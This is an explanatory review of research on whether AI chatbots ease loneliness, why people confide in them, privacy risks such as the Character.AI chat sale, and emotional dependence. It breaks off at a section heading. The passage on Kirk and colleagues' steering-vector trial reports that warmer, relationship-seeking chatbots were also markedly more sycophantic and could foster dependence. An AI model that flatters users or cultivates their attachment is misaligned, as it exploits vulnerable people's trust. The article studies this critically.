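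A friend who writes usually both understands and cares, but readers who know a reply came from an AI judge the two separately. They can tell from the words alone whether it describes their feelings correctly, so it makes little difference who wrote it. To judge whether anybody cares, they rely on what they believe about the author. For Hanna, a chatbot's remark that cooking for two is a hard habit to lose is apt no matter who makes it, but "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you" means much less once she remembers that nobody has been thinking about her.

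Results from other studies differ on the size of the penalty. In an experiment on medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found the same text less empathetic when its label mentioned AI, even alongside a human author. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice. Ratings were slightly lower under the AI label on every measure, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The researchers had dropped almost a third of the original participants for misremembering the instructions, including what the label was, so they put a reminder on every page of a second experiment. In that experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality, and of how far the author seemed to share the reader's emotions, by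 about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Its effects on perceived understanding and on the author's apparent motivation to help did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance.

Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice about somebody else's break-up, whereas Rubin and colleagues' hoped for sympathy about something that had happened to them. Whether anybody cares presumably matters more in the second case. But labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't generally cancel the AI's advantage. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were labelled honestly, and in Wenger and colleagues' studies the AI stayed ahead. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore won't reliably stop them from feeling understood.

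### The British Columbia trial

All of these comparisons concern single messages or short chats, but loneliness can last for years. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weeks of daily support would reduce it. They recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones, and randomly assigned them to one of three routines. Some texted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

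Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, compared with about 2% both for those who talked to an attentive chatbot and for those who wrote fourteen sentences, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how Sam's messages contained more signs of understanding and care than the peers' messages did, and how students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. Students also wrote to Sam as often as they wrote to a human partner, about eight to ten messages a day, but the conversations didn't leave them less lonely at the end of the two weeks.

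Li's explanation is that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and looking after someone else may be part of what makes people feel they matter. The explanation fits the message logs and Rubin and colleagues' study, in which some people would wait just to have a human read their story. But the trial didn't vary how much students could give, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

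There are also more ordinary explanations. A fellow student can invite you to a study group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam, and that a third of the students in that group swapped contact details by the end. The trial compared a chatbot with a possible new friend, so it's not very surprising that texting a student helped more.

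UBC's account warns against reading the result as evidence of harm. Sam didn't make students lonelier, and it did ease their negative moods.

The trial need not contradict De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, in which a chatbot matched a human stranger, because the two teams measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt minutes after a conversation, while Li and colleagues compared loneliness before the trial with loneliness two weeks later. Both found that people felt better straight after talking to a chatbot, but in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long data, the relief was fading by the next day. Hanna could therefore feel better every Sunday night without being any less lonely in November than she was in spring.

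Temporary relief is worth something, just as a painkiller is worth taking for a bad back even though it doesn't heal it. Other trials have measured whether people who seek relief from a chatbot every night come to need it.

### Who is likely to benefit

The best-supported benefit is a modest drop in loneliness among adults from online research panels right after they talk to a chatbot set up to be warm. The participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments were about 40 on average. Lonelier people gained more, according to Sasin. Part of their gain could be regression to the mean, because people who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score lower the next time whatever happens in between. The finding that lonelier people gained more also appears to conflict with a more recent Stanford study, judging by the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for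 Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

Most of the British Columbia students were not very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, suggests that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults. That is plausible, because a housebound widower's alternative to a chatbot is often television or silence. In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot scored almost 12 points better than sitting alone. But the people sitting alone were ordinary online participants who had agreed to put their phones away for 15 minutes, and neither team ran a trial in older or isolated people.

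Earlier research on whether technology reduces loneliness is mixed, and most of it predates chatbots that can hold a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which robot pets and some other technologies didn't significantly reduce loneliness, along with more promising studies in older adults. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas thinks that companions for elderly people or lonely young men would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

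Isolated people can also get help from other people. De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers ring participants two to five times a week for about ten minutes each time. A trial for older adults could compare a chatbot with both calls like these and no contact, and measure loneliness some days after the last conversation.

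## Why do people confide in chatbots, and what can it cost them?

In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 13% of American adults, and 23% of those under 30, said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they hadn't told anyone else. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, one companion user said they had told a chatbot about being bisexual, and another about past actions they weren't proud of. A third wrote, "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband".

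### Why a machine is easier to tell

Cox (2025) explains in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* that people decide whether to reveal something by weighing what they might gain against how the listener might react. (CUIs are conversational user interfaces, such as chatbots and voice assistants.) A woman may keep quiet about a debt because she uses theory of mind to predict that her brother would think less of her. If she believes a chatbot can't think less of anyone, she loses one of her main reasons not to tell it.

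This works even if the machine understands very little. In an experiment Cox cites, people were more likely to admit to something shameful when the interviewer was a disembodied computer voice than when it was a person or a computer agent with a visible body. A more capable chatbot may even make people more guarded. One user of a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions told Cox's team that it didn't feel judgemental and was like journaling. In another of the team's studies, users had privacy concerns about a chatbot that recalled their earlier words exactly.

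Constant availability also makes confiding easier, partly because users don't have to disturb anyone. One Character.AI user valued having "an outlet to vent without bothering someone", according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Other people confide in chatbots because they can't afford professional help. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, and about half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

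Neither advantage requires the model to know anything about the user. A blank diary is always available too, and it never judges anyone.

But unlike a diary, a chatbot can reply, and a reply that shows understanding depends on the model inferring what the user thinks or feels. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) summarises research in which people disclosed more to listeners who seemed warm and accepting, and more to robots they perceived as empathetic. When Hanna's chatbot asked who the second bowl of soup was for, the question invited her to talk and gave her something to talk about. However, a chatbot can also seem empathetic when it uses a stock phrase.

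Users can also change how they think of the chatbot to suit the moment. A participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders, sometimes hesitated to type something that felt stupid, then thought, "it doesn't matter — it's just AI". The same person might want to feel understood a minute later. In The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026), the psychologist Ashleigh Golden suggests that a chatbot combines the safety of a stranger with what seems like deep understanding, but without the risk of really being seen.

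### Give-and-take

According to social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people usually grow close to each other by revealing a little, hearing something in return, and moving on to more private matters as trust builds.

A chatbot can imitate this by talking about itself, and Cox cites several studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that did so. But in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), researchers had a robot talk about its supposed conversations with other people and got the opposite of the result they expected. They suspect that participants didn't see this as genuine sharing, and one participant said it was "like trying to trick me into talking".

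A model can tell a made-up story about itself without any insight into the user, although insight might help it choose the right moment. It can't reproduce the restraint of a real exchange. Two friends who know each other's secrets both have a reason to be discreet, and each sometimes has to stop and let the other speak. The chatbot has no secrets for Hanna to keep, and she can write about her husband's last weeks for an hour without having to listen to anyone else's troubles.

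### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

People who disclose more about themselves to others tend to have closer relationships and better well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern among users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, draws on a survey of 1,131 American adults who had used the service for over a month, 237 of whom also donated chats containing 464,687 messages.

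Participants rated their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", which counted against the total. The average was their well-being score. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways:

| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being | Stronger among people more willing to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
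| Chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 | Yes |
| Described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 | No clear difference |
| Share of donated chats that were companionable | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 | The analysis didn't work |

In the first row, people who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower than other users of similar age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. Single people scored lower than people with partners by about the same amount. The last row is based on a proportion of chats rather than a yes-or-no category, so it isn't directly comparable.

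Zhang and colleagues measured self-disclosure by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I feel less embarrassed sharing personal information with a character chatbot". A high score therefore means that someone finds it easy to open up to a chatbot, not necessarily that they have told it a lot. Among people with average disclosure scores, those who mainly sought companionship scored about 0.3 points lower on well-being than other users. Among people one standard deviation above average, the gap was about 0.7 points. But only about 133 people had chosen companionship as their main reason. With the broader definition in the second row, disclosure changed the gap too little to rule out chance.

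Because the researchers surveyed everyone only once, the study can't show whether confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people confide more. The donated chats make the second explanation very plausible. Among the conversations with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. One user, whose troubles clearly began long before the chat, recalled that foster parents had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Both explanations could also be true. A separate study that followed people over time, reported by PsyPost (2026), suggests that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

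The donated chats may not be typical, either. Donors chose which conversations to share. They also had lower well-being than the other participants and were more comfortable disclosing things to chatbots.

### What the press reported

Some accounts of the study made causal claims that it doesn't support. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* states that people with small social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure anyone's loneliness before and after they sought that support. PhillyVoice's headline, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), also suggests that chatbots may cause loneliness.

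The claim about small networks is also misleading. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they had lower well-being. But the researchers found no evidence that companionship use weakened the link between a small network and low well-being, as it might if chatbots made up for a lack of friends, or that it strengthened the link. A Bayesian comparison of how well two models fit the data favoured the one without such an effect by about 6.5 to 1.

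In the paper's estimates, heavier use in general was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger among people with smaller networks. The article on the Stanford HAI website instead reports that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small networks. The paper's results therefore don't contradict De Freitas and colleagues' finding that lonelier people got more relief from a short chat, although the headline suggested they might.

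### What users expect and what a model can infer

Privacy is a separate cost, because someone can feel much better after a conversation and still regret that a record of it exists.

Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people, seven of whom assumed that their chats had the same legal protection as a therapy session, for example under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business associates and doesn't cover most chatbot services. Kwesi and colleagues argue that people took human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 had never read the privacy policies.

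Other users confide in chatbots despite doubts about privacy. In the Elon survey, 73% of companion users said they were open and honest with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private.

Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for people's tendency to treat emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or their location. One man felt somewhat reassured because he hadn't given ChatGPT any financial information. But a psychiatric history can't be replaced the way a stolen card number can.

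About half of the interviewees took precautions. Some left out names and dates, and one woman asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old character in a book. These measures help, but a model can often infer the missing facts.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, estimated how much personal information a single conversation reveals. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people seeking support, each with a profile from a national health survey, and told it to keep personal information private by default. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. They then gave GPT-5.4 each transcript and asked it to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, job and history of counselling. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, or about seven facts, and three guesses per fact recovered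 41%. When it inferred marital status, its first guess was right 93.5% of the time. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

These figures combine facts the simulated user stated outright with facts GPT-5.4 had to work out, so they don't measure inference alone. The simulated conversations contained about as many personal facts as real counselling transcripts, roughly nine each, but the simulated users revealed how depressed they were about three times as often as real people did, and their sex less than a third as often. A real user would probably reveal less about her mental health and more about her identity, which could make her easier to find.

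*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports research suggesting that models can infer personality traits from ordinary chatbot conversations. Chen and colleagues found that a model's activations reveal a user's age and education. Together, these findings mean that users can't reliably keep a fact private by leaving it out.

The ability that lets a chatbot reply kindly can also help someone exploit the user. A model that infers a death from Hanna's message about the soup can respond gently, but a fraudster with access to stored chats could use the same inference to draw up a list of recent widows.

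### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users can't know who will own their chats later. Character.AI stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and users' chat histories on 1 December.

The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises a statement by California's attorney general. Each chat was tied to a user's profile. The data included IP addresses, which can show roughly where someone is, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some people had shared personal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI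 from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that officials said the sale would also include explicit conversations with children.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in bankruptcy court. Maryland's attorney general complained that the company was offering the conversations to the highest bidder without meaningful safeguards (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The attorneys general also cited the company's privacy policy, in which it had told users that it didn't sell personal information. The only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up one day before its selection (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

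Someone who confessed something to a Character.AI character in 2024 could not have known that the company would put the record of that chat up for sale two years later. A change of owner isn't misuse in itself, and a buyer might protect the chats as well as Character.AI did.

### When telling a machine a secret does harm

It is more useful to ask whether telling a chatbot something exposed a person to a harm they hadn't weighed than to ask whether they said too much, though the term "over-disclosure" seems to imply that there is a correct amount. One woman told Kwesi and colleagues that sharing felt less safe the deeper she went into her feelings, but that "the benefits outweigh the risks". She had considered the danger and accepted it, whereas someone who typed the same words while wrongly believing that HIPAA protected them would not have weighed that risk.

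Even people who know about the risks may struggle to give them much weight. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people's willingness to share health information with a chatbot was more strongly linked to the benefits they saw than to the risks. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees acknowledged possible harm but put immediate relief first. That choice can be reasonable, for example when someone can't afford a counsellor, because the relief is immediate and a data breach may never happen.

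Confiding in a chatbot can also do harm if it takes the place of telling someone who could help. One person with bipolar disorder told the Elon researchers that they described their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to their therapist, fearing he would force them into inpatient treatment. Without the chatbot, this person might have told nobody, in which case talking to it could well be a relief. Or they might eventually have told the therapist, who could have changed the treatment. We can't know from a survey which would have happened, but it matters far more than how private the information was.

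Golden suggests that a chatbot can help someone sort out a confused feeling before taking it to a partner, and that the danger comes when it "stops being a bridge and becomes a destination". Hanna's account of her husband's last weeks in hospital could be this kind of preparation, since finding the words once may make it easier to tell her sister. But she also told the chatbot the amount of his life insurance. It could have comforted her equally well without that detail, which is the one a thief would most want.

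## When does relying on a chatbot become emotional dependence?

In the harmful version of Hanna's story, she talks to the chatbot every evening and is miserable on nights when the service is down. Her misery is better evidence of emotional dependence than her nightly chats, because plenty of people do a crossword every evening and just read a book if the newspaper doesn't arrive.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a felt need for it, with distress at separation from it. It is easy to confuse with several other things:

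| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Spending a lot of time with the chatbot | Hanna chats for an hour most evenings |
| Habit | Using it in response to a cue, without much thought | She opens the app whenever she sits down with a cup of tea |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with one particular figure | After a bad day she wants this chatbot, and another one won't do |
| Emotional dependence | A felt need, with distress at separation | She can't settle when the service is down |
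| Problematic use | Losing control of use, or continuing despite harm | She keeps resolving to stop at eleven, fails, and is exhausted at work |

Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond. A person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and feels distress when separated from it. A toddler shows the third function when he runs off to the slide because he knows his mother is on the bench. A chatbot might serve the second function but not the third, comforting a user every night without ever making her feel brave enough to go out.

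### How researchers measure dependence

Most researchers measure emotional dependence with questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored it from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The study separately measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life. Scales of problematic use typically cover behaviour such as trying and failing to cut back, an example from PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*.

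Some questionnaires don't distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have adapted many "AI dependence" scales from older smartphone or social media scales, with questions about craving and withdrawal. A student who can't finish her code without ChatGPT may be frantic during an outage the night before a deadline. She would score high on such a scale even if she felt nothing for the chatbot.

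Hours of use alone aren't enough to identify emotional dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who spend the same amount of time with a chatbot may use it for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing distress. Even daily use may be mainly routine. In a study that Petrova (2025) describes in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, users' bonds with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

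Taking the chatbot away is a more direct test. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group showed no significant change in emotional state compared with the one-day group, which suggests that most regular users can lose access without lasting distress.

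But the study probably missed the people most likely to be dependent. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who dreads losing a companion would be unlikely to sign up. Most participants also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour can make people dependent, researchers need to vary that behaviour and follow users over time.

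### A chatbot with an adjustable level of warmth

In the spring of 2025, in the trial that followed their survey of 2,028 British adults, Kirk and colleagues set out to vary how far a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, as a drug trial varies the dose. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and acts invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

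The researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations as it runs, to push the chatbot's behaviour in a chosen direction. They chose this over written instructions because users can often override instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

To make the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. An algorithm then adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations made the first sort of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second sort more likely. They applied it at one layer of a downloadable model, Llama 3.1 70B:

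new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose of the vector. At +1 the model gets the whole vector and is most relationship-seeking. At 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is least relationship-seeking. The trial also used +0.5 and −0.5.

The vector was much harder to override than written instructions. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This test used stronger doses than the trial did, however. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking at higher doses, but no less coherent.

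Roughly 400 people talked to each of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person would discuss emotional topics or debate British policy, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. A second group of 1,506 people had one session and then answered questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to them, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

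### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still find it very hard to go without it.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table shows how much higher, on scales from 0 to 100, the two relationship-seeking versions scored than the two relationship-avoiding ones over the month.

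| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
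| Seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking chatbots slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. This supports Kirk and colleagues' concern about training chatbots on people's first impressions.

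By contrast, the sadness people felt about stopping at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster among those with a relationship-seeking chatbot. Meanwhile, their feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it also fell faster with the warmer versions.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. This might be an early form of withdrawal, or the mild regret people feel when an evening class ends. A questionnaire two weeks later could have helped to distinguish the two, since that kind of regret soon passes.

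Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left, at 66 points compared with 36. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session.

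However, the relationship-seeking versions didn't clearly receive more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people probably said goodbye just to be polite.

### More warmth was not always more appealing

The effects peaked at the half dose, +0.5. People found this version the most engaging, grew most attached to it, and were most likely to want AI companionship in future. At the full dose, the chatbot put some people off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that gushes or claims a life history may cause a reaction like the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

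Ordinary chatbots aren't far from the peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28. A company that tuned its chatbot to keep users engaged could end up near +0.5 without intending to make anyone dependent.

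The vector may have changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In laboratory tests, the model gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at a dose of −1.5 and 89% of the time at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more agreeable, so the results can't show how much of the attachment came from claimed feelings rather than flattery.

### No gain in well-being, and little effect from memory

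Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00. Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot made people feel better immediately afterwards, by 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study had similarly found brief relief that didn't build up.

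People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy debaters finished better off than people who had had only one session, while those who discussed emotional topics finished about the same as that group, so the gap doesn't mean that the emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful.

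Emotional topics also raised reliance by 8.6 points, much more than the chatbot's warmth did, and the gap widened over the month. But the reliance score included whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice. Someone discussing insomnia has more advice to act on than someone discussing housing policy, so part of this result comes from the topics themselves.

Giving the chatbot a memory had hardly any effect. Half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and their emotions. They rated its memory at 84 on a 100-point scale, compared with 33 among people whose chatbot had no memory. Yet memory didn't make the chatbot more likeable or engaging, and it didn't affect well-being. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious.

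A friendly manner may have partly substituted for memory by giving people the impression that the chatbot knew them. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold version did.

### How an odds ratio of 1.28 becomes one person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four groups:

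| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

They treat the last row as a sign that dependency is forming. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot were more likely to fall in that row than people with a relationship-avoiding one (odds ratio 1.28).

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that the odds are 28% higher, which is not the same as 28% more people. To convert it into a number of people, we need the rate among users of the cold chatbots. The rate across the whole trial was 23%, so about 21% is a reasonable figure, and the calculation then goes as follows:

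1. A rate of 21% gives odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a rate of 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
4. The difference between the two rates is 25.4% − 21.0% = 4.4 percentage points.
5. One divided by 0.044 is about 23.

Epidemiologists call this last figure the number needed to harm. If 23 people used a relationship-seeking chatbot, about six would show the dependency pattern, compared with about five if they used a cold one.

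The estimate is quite uncertain. Kirk and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.0 to 1.6. That range corresponds to anywhere from almost no extra people to about one in 11. The result was stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, which is closest to how people use companions. Compared with people who debated policy with a cold chatbot, their odds ratio was 1.70, or one extra person in 11.

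"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. The main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a few points while her enjoyment fell by a few could count as showing signs of dependency, even if she never lost sleep over the chatbot. The pattern could be an early stage of something worse, but a four-week trial can't show how many people would get worse.

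### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran another four-week trial. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three tasks. The versions were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. The tasks were to talk about anything, a set personal topic, or a set impersonal one.

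The team's two accounts of the results differ. In the March 2025 preprint, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less emotionally dependent at the end than people who used text, and that personal conversations led to less dependence than open-ended ones. The differences were small, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers reported no significant effects of the conditions.

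The later account is easier to believe because, in the preprint, the researchers adjusted their comparisons for how long each person used the chatbot, even though the conditions themselves affected usage time. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, then comparing only people who talked for equally long would remove that effect and could make the voice look safer than it is.

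Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more fared worse. In the preprint, those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for each person's earlier scores. They also spent less time with other people.

The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, and adjusting for her loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for that. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent, but nobody knows which came first.

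Very few participants were heavy users by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the person who used it most averaged under 28. Dependence was also low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

Fang and colleagues' trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the conditions over the four weeks, but they point out that holidays or the change of season could have caused this. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a single-session group only partly makes up for the lack of a group without a chatbot, because people weren't assigned to it at random.

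The two trials don't really conflict over whether a chatbot's style can foster dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that differed greatly in whether they sought a relationship, and they had about twice as many participants. Fang and colleagues mainly varied the voice and the topic, and their text condition used ordinary ChatGPT, which could already be quite friendly. With a smaller contrast and fewer participants, they could have missed an effect as large as the one Kirk and colleagues found.

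### How common is emotional reliance among ChatGPT users?

Both trials had people talk to a chatbot on a schedule, so neither shows how many people become dependent on a chatbot they chose themselves. Chatbot companies are better placed to find out because they can study what their users write.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, as did about 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for fairly serious signs, such as an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

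OpenAI's figure is less than a hundredth of the 23% of participants who showed the dependency pattern in Kirk and colleagues' study. Most of the gap must come from the different definitions. Kirk and colleagues counted anyone whose ratings drifted in a particular direction, however slightly, while OpenAI counted people whose messages suggested a problem. The true share of users with a troubling dependence could well lie between the two figures, but neither team measured it.

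OpenAI's method probably misses some people who are emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Its researchers had already worked with the MIT Media Lab on detecting emotional use, as described in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), Jason Phang and colleagues built automated classifiers that look for emotional cues in conversations. Such a classifier can detect a message like "I can't cope without you", but not the distress of someone who has never mentioned it to the chatbot or who is upset because she can't log in. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding few dependent users, and outsiders can't inspect the chats to check its count.

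The share of messages about personal matters doesn't measure emotional dependence. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But someone who sends two messages about her divorce for every hundred about spreadsheets might still be unable to do without the ones about her divorce.

### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

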